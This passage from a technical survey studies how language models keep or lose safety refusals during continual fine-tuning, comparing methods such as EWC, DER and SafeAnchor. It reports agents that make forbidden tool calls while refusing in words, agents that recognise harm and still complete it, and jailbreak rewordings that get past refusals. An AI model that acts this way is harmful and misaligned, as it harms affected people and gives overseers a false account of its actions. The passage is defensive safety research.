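$$\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_t(\theta; \mathcal{D}_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_t \in \mathcal{B},$$

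where $\mathcal{B}$ is a "safety basin", a connected region around the safety-trained parameters in which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. The change matters because a penalty has a price. If the new task gains enough from a move, training will pay the penalty and make the move. A constraint rules the move out whatever the gain. (They could not enforce it directly, since the measurement is expensive and has no usable gradient, and chose to filter the training examples instead.)

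Their version is still weaker than the condition above. They want the model to stay in the basin throughout training, but $t$ counts tasks, so the formula applies only at the end of each one. $\mathcal{B}$ also depends on the harmful prompts used to measure the attack success rate. If those prompts aren't updated after the model learns chemistry, the basin doesn't change either, and the model could stay inside it while answering harmful chemistry questions.

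### The two-parameter example, continued

The earlier EWC example shows how this can happen. It had two parameters, both anchored at 0, with Fisher values of 100 and 1, and a new task that pulled both toward 1. With the penalty, the first parameter stopped at about 0.01 and the second at 0.5.

Let the old task now be safety training, so that the Fisher values come from harmful requests in subjects the model already knew. The new task is chemistry. Suppose that refusing harmful chemistry requests depends on the second parameter, with a curvature of 100, and that 0 is the safe value there as well. The safety loss after training is

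$$\text{old inputs:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\cdot 0.01^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\cdot 0.5^2 \approx 0.13,$$

$$\text{new inputs:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\cdot 0.5^2 = 12.5.$$

The loss was also 12.5 earlier, when the program measured importance on the wrong examples. This time it used the right examples and got the right values, but it measured them before the new domain existed. Anyone who reran the old safety test would see almost no change.

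A stronger penalty doesn't help much. With $\lambda = 100$, the second parameter would also stay near 0.01, but the loss on chemistry would fall only from 1 to 0.99, so the model would learn almost no chemistry. With the weaker penalty, the next task switch makes the problem worse, because Online EWC moves its anchor to the current parameters. From then on, the penalty pulls the second parameter toward 0.5, the value at which the model complies with harmful chemistry requests, and any later safety training has to work against that pull.

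The problem arises in EWC's derivation, where Kirkpatrick and colleagues split the data into two independent parts, one for each task. This is reasonable for tasks, because a task is defined by its data. But a harmful chemistry request belongs to both safety and chemistry, and in the example it is in neither dataset, because the safety data predate the chemistry data and the chemistry data contain only harmless questions. A better estimate of the Fisher information would not change this. Even the exact distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$, without any Gaussian approximation, can only preserve what the old data implied about the parameters.

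One measurement in the original EWC paper bears on whether real networks are like the example. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher values for different versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. When two versions differed only in a small square of pixels, the network relied on similar weights for both, in all layers. When they differed in most of the image, it used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. By analogy, refusal in an unfamiliar domain might depend partly on weights that looked unimportant before and partly on weights that EWC already protects. In that case, refusal would probably carry over to new domains some of the time.

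### Refusal in chat and in tool use

The best-studied new skill is acting through software. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as a web browser, a database query or a payment form. Most refusal training teaches a model what to write, but a tool call is a different kind of output.

Older agents often attempted harmful tasks. In 2024, a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviors that the same model refused in chat, although people had reworded the requests to get past its refusals. *SafeArena* (2025) paired 250 harmful web tasks with 250 safe ones. GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and only 34.4% of the safe ones, so lack of skill probably prevented more harm than refusal did. Refusal rates also vary widely between agents. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that the small computer-use model of that name refused 94.2% of the harmful tasks in one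 test, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 3.8%.

A model can even refuse and comply in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time mock tools in six fields, such as pharmacy and law, and counted the cases in which a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. With a prompt that stressed safety, the range across the six models fell to 1–31%. Some of these cases may be less serious than they appear, since a model could have opened a file, seen patient records and then declined to go on.

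The field also made a large difference. Averaged over the models, 56% of the runs in human resources contained no forbidden call, compared with 20% in education. If refusal were one general skill that a model either has or lacks, we would expect results to vary less between fields, though the tools and scenarios also differed.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools, and looked only at the requests the model had refused in chat. The table gives their results for ordinary tool prompts, without added pressure.

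| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |

Qwen and Llama refuse about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals fail to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R does best mainly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

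Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal state that separates harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool at all. The weaker signal therefore does not fully explain the missing refusals, and refusal in chat and refusal in tool use seem to share some mechanisms but not all.

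In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They tested whether the models would fetch a web page to help with other harmful requests. In three of the models, the share of harmful requests that led to a call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and these models still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The effect of training on written refusals can therefore extend to a kind of output that was absent from the training data.

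The same recipe damaged the other four models. Two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one lost about a fifth of its harmless calls. Nawal and colleagues ran the recipe once per model, so the split between successes and failures may be partly due to chance.

No training took place between the chat test and the tool test, so these models did not forget anything. The usual measures of forgetting, such as backward transfer, would therefore not detect the failure.

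### Harm that no single input shows

Even a program that could inspect every input might not be able to tell which ones concern safety. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks for computer-use agents in which the instruction $I$ and each screen $o_i$ are harmless but the combination is not:

$$\text{harm}(I) = \text{false}, \quad \text{harm}(o_i) = \text{false for every } i, \quad \text{harm}(I, o_1, \dots, o_n) = \text{true}.$$

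In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C. Her client record, on another page, says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning. To check that no single screen revealed the harm, Zhou and colleagues showed a model individual screens and asked whether it was safe to go on. The model's answers did not distinguish the harmful version of a task from the safe one in any of 600 statistical tests.

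Without extended reasoning, general-purpose models outside the paper's "proprietary" group, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, carried out the harmful booking or its equivalent in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs. With reasoning, the range was 17.5% to 51.9%. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, it fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, never exceeded 3.6%, but several of them left many harmless tasks undone. GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort did well on both measures, with 3.6% harmful actions and 83.6% of the harmless tasks completed.

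The reasoning models whose harmful runs the researchers examined wrote down the conflict in half or more of those runs and then confirmed the booking anyway. Like the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, they could recognize harm and still not refuse it. The problem isn't purely one of safety, because the agents overlooked limits somewhat more often when Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits with budget limits.

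These screens are hard to label for continual learning, because a program that sorts examples one at a time into "safety" and "other" would put every one of them under "other". Harm can also build up over a series of actions. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks whose steps are each legitimate alone but harmful in sequence. The coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-Coder, complied in 73.6% of cases.

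### The case for calling safety a task

Safety may be less special than this suggests. Developers train refusal in a phase that has a beginning, an end and a dataset of requests and refusals. The loss can be the same next-token loss used to teach a model to code. By these criteria, safety training is a task, and when later fine-tuning weakens refusal, the model is simply forgetting an earlier task.

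Research on why networks forget gives this view some support. Under the approximation that EWC uses, a step of length 1 away from a minimum raises the old loss by about half the curvature in that direction. For example, in a network with 1,000 parameters, of which ten have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none, a step of length 1 in a random direction raises the old loss by 0.5 on average, while the same step along one of the ten sharp directions raises it by 50. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that updates for a new task line up with the sharp directions of the old one, much as if an attacker had picked them, even though these directions are so rare that one would expect training to miss them almost entirely. Part of the theory covers only deep linear networks, which are a simplified kind, so applying it to refusal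 in a language model is an extrapolation. But the mechanism does not depend on whether the old loss came from pictures of digits or from refusals, and it would explain why harmless data can do so much damage.

The objection is probably right about erosion. It does not follow that safety asks for the same thing as a task. Let $\mathcal{S}_0$ be the requests in the original safety training. A method that prevents forgetting perfectly guarantees that

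$$\pi_{\theta_n}(\cdot \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{S}_0,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters at the end of that training. The safety condition covers all of $\mathcal{X}$, which is much larger. In the chemistry example, the model kept its old refusals almost perfectly and still became unsafe in chemistry. In the tool-use tests the weights had not changed at all, so the model retained everything, and it made unsafe calls anyway.

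How much the two views differ in practice depends on how far refusal generalizes. If a model that refuses everything harmful in $\mathcal{S}_0$ also refused everything harmful in $\mathcal{X}$, protecting the old task would be enough. The three successful models of Nawal and colleagues suggest that refusal can generalize quite far, but the 51.9% for Qwen suggests that it can also fail badly to do so. Treating safety as a first task, as several studies do, is a sensible way to keep what the original training achieved, since a model that loses its refusals on $\mathcal{S}_0$ is unsafe on $\mathcal{X}$ as well. But a study that tests only the old kinds of harmful request cannot show that the model is safe in the subject it has just learned.

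### Domain-incremental learning with half the labels missing

Domain-incremental learning is the closest of the three standard scenarios to safety. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (2024) gives the example of recognizing the same objects indoors and then outdoors. Safety fits this scenario fairly well, since a model has to decide whether to comply or refuse whether the subject is coding or chemistry. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that inferring the domain can be hard and isn't always the best way to solve such a problem.

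Domain-incremental Split MNIST differs from safety training and what follows it in the data each task provides. In the benchmark, the network labels each digit as the first or second of its pair, and every new pair comes with examples of both. Suppose "first" stands for a harmless request and "second" for a harmful one. Training on zeros and ones with both labels would then correspond to safety training. To match the training that follows, each later task would contain only the first digit of its pair (2, 4, 6 or 8). A network that always answered "first" would score perfectly on the data for those tasks, but it would mislabel every 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the test.

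Ordinary fine-tuning data usually contain harmless requests and helpful answers, with no examples of harmful requests in the new domain. Preserving the model's responses to old examples may or may not help it handle those requests. Developers could add the missing examples, but they would need to know what a harmful request in the new domain looks like. The form of a refusal can also change, since a chat model refuses in writing and an agent refuses by not making the tool call.

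### Robustness and fairness

Other properties that should hold across all tasks run into similar trouble. One is adversarial robustness, the ability of an image classifier to give the right answer even when somebody has altered the image slightly in order to fool it. The usual training method looks for the worst small change to each image and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right].$$

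Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Like safety, this requirement concerns the worst case. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that networks easily lose robustness when they learn new tasks, and that keeping the old outputs is not enough to preserve it. For example, $f(x) = 1$ and $g(x) = 1 + 10(x-1)$ both equal 1 at $x = 1$, but moving $x$ by 0.1 changes $g$ by 1 and leaves $f$ unchanged. Checking only the output at $x = 1$ would miss this difference. Ru and colleagues therefore restrict each weight update to preserve both the network's outputs on old images and how fast those outputs change as the image changes.

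In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) aimed to make a network robust on each new task and keep it robust on the old ones, a goal that would also suit safety. Combining adversarial training with distillation worked poorly. The network often mistakes the worst-case version of a new image for one of the old classes, so learning the new task means lowering the score for that class, while distillation penalizes that change. Cho and colleagues got better results by training the new task only on the outputs for its own classes. The goals do not always conflict. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), added training terms usually improved robustness without lowering ordinary performance.

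Robustness is an easier problem than safety behavior in one respect, because each new task includes labeled images and a program can compute the worst small change to any of them. No comparable procedure can start from a harmless chemistry question and generate every harmful one that a model should refuse.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of fairness. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of fake face images on 11 datasets in chronological order, each from a different generation method. The training data labeled images only as real or fake, and the researchers used information on age, gender and skin tone only for testing. Of the six continual-learning methods, SOYO ended with the highest average accuracy, about 93%, but also the largest gap in accuracy between skin tones on the first dataset, 0.547 on a scale where 0 means equal treatment. Plain training,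 which forgot far more overall, had a gap of 0.414. A detector that trained on all the data so far at every stage had a gap of only 0.062, so the large gap was not inherent in the task. SOYO kept accuracy nearly equal for men and women, so retaining one kind of fairness did not guarantee retaining another.

Das and colleagues then examined which groups EWC protects. They computed the Fisher values on one group's images and compared them with the values for the whole dataset. Where the two differ, the penalty is weak on some of the weights that matter for that group. Group size did not fully explain the differences. Women with dark skin made up about 12% of the training data but got better protection than women with medium skin tones, who made up about 34%. EWC's importance weights are averages over the data available at the task switch. Such an average can protect a group poorly even when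 the data includes its images, and the data includes no harmful requests from domains the model has yet to learn.

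## Treating safety training as an earlier task with a known end

When a company fine-tunes its model for a customer, at least one task boundary is easy to locate. The company first trains the model to refuse harmful requests and later trains it on the customer's data. Because the company runs both stages, it doesn't have to detect the switch, and it can copy the parameters, store examples or compute importance weights before fine-tuning begins.

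Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied continual learning to this setting directly. They called safety training task 1 and the customer's data task 2, and tested whether six existing methods could teach a model the second without losing the first. The goal is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the parameters at the end of safety training and $\theta^*$ those after training on the customer's data. Both losses are averages over the safety dataset, so this goal is weaker than safe behavior on every input.

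### Six methods and one switch

In task 1, the team safety-trained base versions of LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on 10,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. In task 2, each model trained on 5,000 math word problems (GSM8K), 5,000 movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python coding problems. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

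Every method carries something over from the end of task 1. EWC keeps the parameters and their Fisher values. A-GEM keeps safety examples and uses them to correct updates that would raise the safety loss. Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps safety examples together with the safe model's outputs on them. Refresh Learning also replays stored examples, but it takes a small "unlearning" step before each update so that the model doesn't memorize old data too closely.

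LwF keeps a copy of the safe model but no safety data. In this version, the model being trained has to match the copy's last hidden state on the customer's examples. The last hidden state is the list of numbers from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities.

MagMax merges the models after training and does not change the training itself. For each weight, it compares how far the weight had moved from its base value after task 1 and after task 2, keeps the larger change, and multiplies it by a scaling factor. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and math training brought it back to 0.1 above its base value, MagMax keeps the 0.3 increase and scales it.

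The table gives the results for LLaMA2-7B on harmless data. Each cell has the ASR first and then the score on the new task.

| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
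| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |

The three methods that keep safety examples held the attack success rate below 2% on every task, mostly with small losses in task performance, though Refresh Learning lost eight points on sentiment. The coding test has only 164 problems, so the difference between 18.9% and 20.7% is three problems.

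EWC did badly on both tasks. On math, it left the ASR at 44.8%. On code, it lowered the ASR to 8.7%, but the model solved 14 problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. The penalty looks too weak for math and too strong for code. A provider could tune its strength for each customer, but that would take several training runs each time.

LwF did better than one might expect of a method that never shows the model a harmful request. A hidden state contains much more information than the few likely next tokens, so preserving it on math problems may keep the network from changing much anywhere. That would also fit LwF's math score, the lowest of the seven.

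### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Customers sometimes upload harmful examples, by accident or on purpose. The switch from task 1 to task 2 then no longer separates safety from the rest of training, because part of task 2 teaches the opposite of task 1. Alssum and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the math data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Their comparison included Lisa, an existing defense that alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data. The last column shows over-refusal after training with 10% harmful data.

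| Method | ASR, harmless data | ASR, 10% harmful | ASR, 20% harmful | ASR, 30% harmful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |

DER held up well even with few stored examples. Reducing them from 250 to 50 raised its ASR at a 10% share only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A-GEM had done very well on harmless data, but its ASR rose to 16.6% on math and 15.0% on sentiment.

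LwF collapsed somewhere between 10% and 20% harmful data. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier work showing that distillation becomes difficult when the new data differ greatly from the teacher model's training data. LwF also has no stored refusals to counter the harmful answers. The point of collapse is uncertain because the main results list the same ASR for LwF with harmless data and with 10% harmful data on each of the three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). Separately trained models would be unlikely to match this exactly. If one set of numbers is a copying error, LwF may start to fail well before 20%.

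DER's low ASR came with over-refusal rates of 14.4% on math, 8.9% on sentiment and 16.1% on code, while LwF's rates stayed at or below 3.0%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data make a model more sensitive to anything that looks harmful. The buffer may add to this, since DER stored only harmful requests with refusals.

On GSM8K, the other two models also had much lower attack success rates with DER than with plain fine-tuning, at 7.1% against 83.7% for Mistral and 4.0% against 78.8% for Gemma. With LwF, Mistral's rate was 12.5%, but it lost 13 points on math.

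### Training order and longer sequences

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models on a safety task and an ordinary task in both orders. One of their safety tasks was BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. When a model trained on BBQ and then on an ordinary question-answering task, its accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 points, to 55%. In the opposite order, accuracy on the ordinary task fell by only one point. The models also forgot more about some demographic groups than about others. Answering questions about bias isn't the same as refusing requests, so refusal may not decline by the same amount.

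Providers can't always follow the obvious advice to do safety training last. A fine-tuning service is designed to train the model on the customer's data after the provider's safety training, and a model that keeps learning has no last stage. A provider could repeat the safety training after each new task, but it would have to identify when each task ends.

With more than two tasks, the order of the later ones also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Llama-3-8B started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order. Science questions raised it to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final ASR averaged 47.7% when they came last. Safety didn't always worsen with each task. In one order,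 Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, though it never returned to its starting value of 52.1%.

In the same experiments, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 safety examples and the original model's outputs on them before the first task, and never changed this buffer. With a variant of DER that also trains on the stored answers, the attack success rate (ASR) after all three tasks was between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama across all task orders. The method also made Mistral refuse 61.5% of a set of difficult harmless requests, up from 13.0%.

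When the models only had to match the stored outputs, Mistral ended with an average ASR of 46.7%, close to its initial 52.1%. The method retained the original behavior as intended, but the original model complied with about half the harmful requests. Preventing forgetting can't make a model much safer than it was when its outputs were stored.

### SafeAnchor: a safety check after every domain

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, made much more use of later boundaries. They adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples for each domain and a new LoRA adapter each time. Their method works as follows:

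1. Before the first domain, the program computes the Fisher information on 500 safety examples. EWC keeps one value per parameter, but SafeAnchor looks for directions, meaning combinations of adapter parameters that strongly affect the model's answers to these examples. It keeps as many as it needs to cover 90% of the total. About eight per layer were enough, in layers with 131,072 adapter parameters. Together they form the *safety subspace*. The program also measures how often the model refuses 200 other harmful prompts.
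2. While the model trains on a domain, the program removes most of each update that lies along these directions, with more freedom in layers that matter less for safety. An extra loss term keeps the model's outputs on the safety examples close to those it gave just before the current domain.
3. When the domain ends, the program repeats the refusal test. If the result is below 95% of the original, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and data from the domain. It can get one more such round if the first isn't enough.
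4. The program then recomputes the safety directions on the same 500 examples with the changed model, merges them with the old ones, and goes on to the next domain.

The merging in step 4 limits the number of directions, but it can lose some of the old ones. Suppose there is one old direction and one new one, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. After merging, the average of the two accounts for $(1+c)/2$ of the total variance. For $c = 0.9$ this is 95%, which is above the 90% limit, so the program keeps only the average and drops the difference. For $c = 0.7$ it is 85%, so the program keeps both. A subspace that turns slowly can therefore move away from where it began without gaining dimensions.

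Guo and colleagues later added finance and science. They measured safety by averaging three 0-to-100 scores for refusing harmful requests, giving truthful answers and avoiding social bias. SafeGrad, the best of the other methods, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
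| 10% safety data in every domain | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

EWC scored 52.1 after code, so it again retained little. SafeAnchor scored only 1.3 points below plain fine-tuning on the domains themselves. The order of the first three domains had little effect on its final score, which ranged from 83.9 to 85.2 across all six orders. Plain fine-tuning also varied little (40.5 to 44.9), unlike in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. It's hard to say why, because the two teams used different tasks, models and measures of safety.

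SafeAnchor slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The score falls about two points per domain, and at that pace ten more domains would bring it to about 62. The test in step 3 should prevent this, because it compares each result with the original model. A 5% tolerance on a score of 91.4 gives a floor of 86.8, but the average had already fallen to 85.2 after the code domain. The test covers only refusal, so it can miss a loss of truthfulness or a rise in bias. It triggered a repair in three of 15 cases, and testing and repair together added 1.5 points to the final score.

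### How much the later switches add

Without the update in step 4, SafeAnchor scored 80.1 after three domains, 5.1 points lower than with it. Plain fine-tuning scored only 43.6, so directions computed once, before the first domain, seem to provide most of the protection. The comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because this version still tested and repaired the model after every domain. If the 5.1 points from the update and the 1.5 points from testing and repair simply add up, a version without either step would score about 79.

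Guo and colleagues also measured how far the subspace moved. The average cosine between the original directions and those computed after training on code was 0.82, against 0.006 for random subspaces of the same size. This explains why the old directions remained useful. But the program always computed the directions on the same 500 examples, so the result doesn't show that they cover harmful requests specific to medicine or law.

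*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. For each of several domains, it compares an adapter trained on domain data alone with one trained on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between their weights is the change that makes that domain's adapter safe. The average cosine between these changes across domains was only 0.028, so knowing the correction for one domain barely helps predict the correction for another. This is compatible with the 0.82, which comes from comparing successive versions of one model on fixed examples. The low cosine suggests that a model may need different protection after it learns a new domain, and that recomputing the directions on old examples may not provide it.

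Researchers also dispute whether weights contain a separate safety subspace. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change along supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did math performance, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much. They derived their directions from the weight change during safety training, not from Fisher information, so the result doesn't refute SafeAnchor. But SafeAnchor's results also suggest some overlap between safety directions and those useful for domain tasks. When Guo and colleagues removed the safety directions completely from every update, domain performance fell by 4.4 points, so they relaxed the rule in some layers.

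### One known moment or every switch

These methods use boundaries in two quite different ways. Let $R_0$ be whatever a method records at the end of safety training, such as parameters, examples or directions. DER and the version of EWC that Alssum and colleagues tested then train on

$$\mathcal{L}_n(\theta) + P(\theta; R_0)$$

at every later step $n$, where $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss on the current data and $P$ is the term that protects safety. Nothing in $P$ depends on how many tasks have passed. The later data could be one task, twenty tasks or a gradual mixture, and the program would do the same thing. After its one recording, such a method is boundary-agnostic.

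SafeAnchor replaces the record whenever a domain ends. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters at the end of domain $k$,

$$R_k = U(R_{k-1}, \theta_k),$$

where $U$ is the update rule. It needs to know when each domain ends. EWC in its usual form does as well, since it adds a penalty for every finished task, as *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes out for a sequence of any length. The EWC baseline in the SafeAnchor experiments also recomputed its Fisher values for each domain. Its score of 52.1 therefore doesn't tell us how EWC would do with a single penalty for safety and nothing else.

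| Method | Recorded at the end of safety training | Done at every later switch |
|---|---|---|
| EWC for safety alone | Parameters, Fisher values | Nothing |
| LwF with the safe model as teacher | Copy of the model | Nothing |
| DER with a fixed buffer | Safety examples, outputs on them | Nothing |
| EWC for all tasks | Parameters, Fisher values | Adds a penalty for the finished task |
| SafeAnchor | Safety directions, refusal score | Tests, repairs if necessary, updates the directions and the reference outputs |

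Several other recent methods need to know only one task boundary, the point where safety training ends and fine-tuning begins. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) use safety examples once to choose new coordinates for the weights, then freeze the 10% of those coordinates that matter most for refusal. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the average failure score across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak from 53.8 to 14.7. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights cut it only to 34.0. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) computes its Fisher information once, when fine-tuning begins.

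Bach and colleagues' method works even without a recording. They train only on the examples in each batch whose gradients are close to the median size. On a sequence of four tasks, this reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B from 16.6% to 6.0%.

The need for one known moment is easy to meet for safety training, because the developer knows when it ended. Anyone who downloads the finished model has the parameters from that moment. If they don't have the safety data, they can use a public dataset instead, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. Which moment to choose can be unclear, since Olmo 3, for example, refused most reliably after supervised fine-tuning and somewhat less reliably after the later stages. If the developer adds more safety training later, the program will need a new recording, but the developer will know when to make it.

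A fixed record can become outdated when the model learns a new domain, as in the earlier chemistry example. An updated record can instead preserve damage. In step 2 of SafeAnchor, the reference outputs come from the model before it trained on the current domain, so after four domains the loss term preserves behavior that has already eroded four times. Using the original model as the reference would avoid this and need no later switch.

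A test with only two tasks can't distinguish these approaches, because it ends before the second switch. Until then, EWC with one penalty and EWC with a new penalty for each task are the same method, so the 44.8% on math applies equally to both. Such a test also doesn't show how losses build up. SafeAnchor was less than six points ahead of SafeGrad after medicine, but 27 points ahead after five domains.

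SafeAnchor received each domain as a separate dataset, so the switches between domains were already marked. If medical, legal and coding examples arrived mixed together in changing proportions, the program would have to determine from the data when to run its tests and updates.

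## Finding task switches in an unlabeled stream

Without task labels, a program can use a detector to estimate from the data when the task switches, and take its snapshot then. Or it can update the importance weights at every training step, so that it doesn't need to know when the switch happens.

### Recognizing the game

The first EWC experiments already included a detector. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not tell their Atari agent which game it was playing. They treated the game as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unobserved state changes now and then and that each state makes some observations more likely than others. Each game had its own generative model, which gives a probability to what appears on the screen. With $z_n$ for the game at step $n$ and $x_n$ for the observation, the probability of game $k$ is

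$$P(z_n = k \mid x_{1:n}) \propto p(x_n \mid k)\sum_j P(z_n = k \mid z_{n-1} = j)\,P(z_{n-1} = j \mid x_{1:n-1}).$$

The sum is the probability of game $k$ before the new frame arrives, and the first factor measures how likely the frame is under that game. Suppose there are two games, each continues from one frame to the next with probability 99%, and the program is 99% sure that the first is running. Then several frames arrive that are each ten times as likely under the second game. The probability of the second game rises to 17% after one such frame, 68% after two and 95% after three, so a short run of these frames is enough to detect a switch, while a single odd frame has little effect.

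When a new generative model explained the recent screens better than any existing one, the program added it to the pool and treated the game as new. Each inferred game had its own replay memory and its own small set of parameters. As a control, the researchers gave the agent each game's true label, which improved its score only modestly. Atari games are easy to tell apart, though, because their screens look very different.

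### Waiting for the loss to settle

Training computes the loss anyway, so using it as a signal takes less extra computation than using a set of generative models. *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) used the loss to decide when to update importance weights. A low, steady loss suggests that the network has learned the current material, so this is a good time to protect what it knows.

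Their importance weights come from an earlier method, Memory Aware Synapses, which measures how strongly the network's output $F$ reacts to each parameter:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial F(x_k)}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|.$$

As in EWC, a penalty then pulls each parameter toward its anchor with a force proportional to $\Omega_i$. The detector keeps a sliding window of recent losses, with mean $\mu_W$ and standard deviation $\sigma_W$, and triggers an update when

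$$\mu_W < \delta_\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_W < \delta_\sigma,$$

where the experimenter chooses the two thresholds. The program recomputes the importance weights, moves the anchor to the current parameters and switches the detector off. Otherwise it would trigger again and again on the same plateau. The detector switches back on only after a peak, when the window mean rises above $\mu_{\text{old}} + \sigma_{\text{old}}$, the values from the last plateau. If that plateau had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean has to exceed 0.35 before another plateau can count. A change so gradual that the loss never peaks would go unnoticed.

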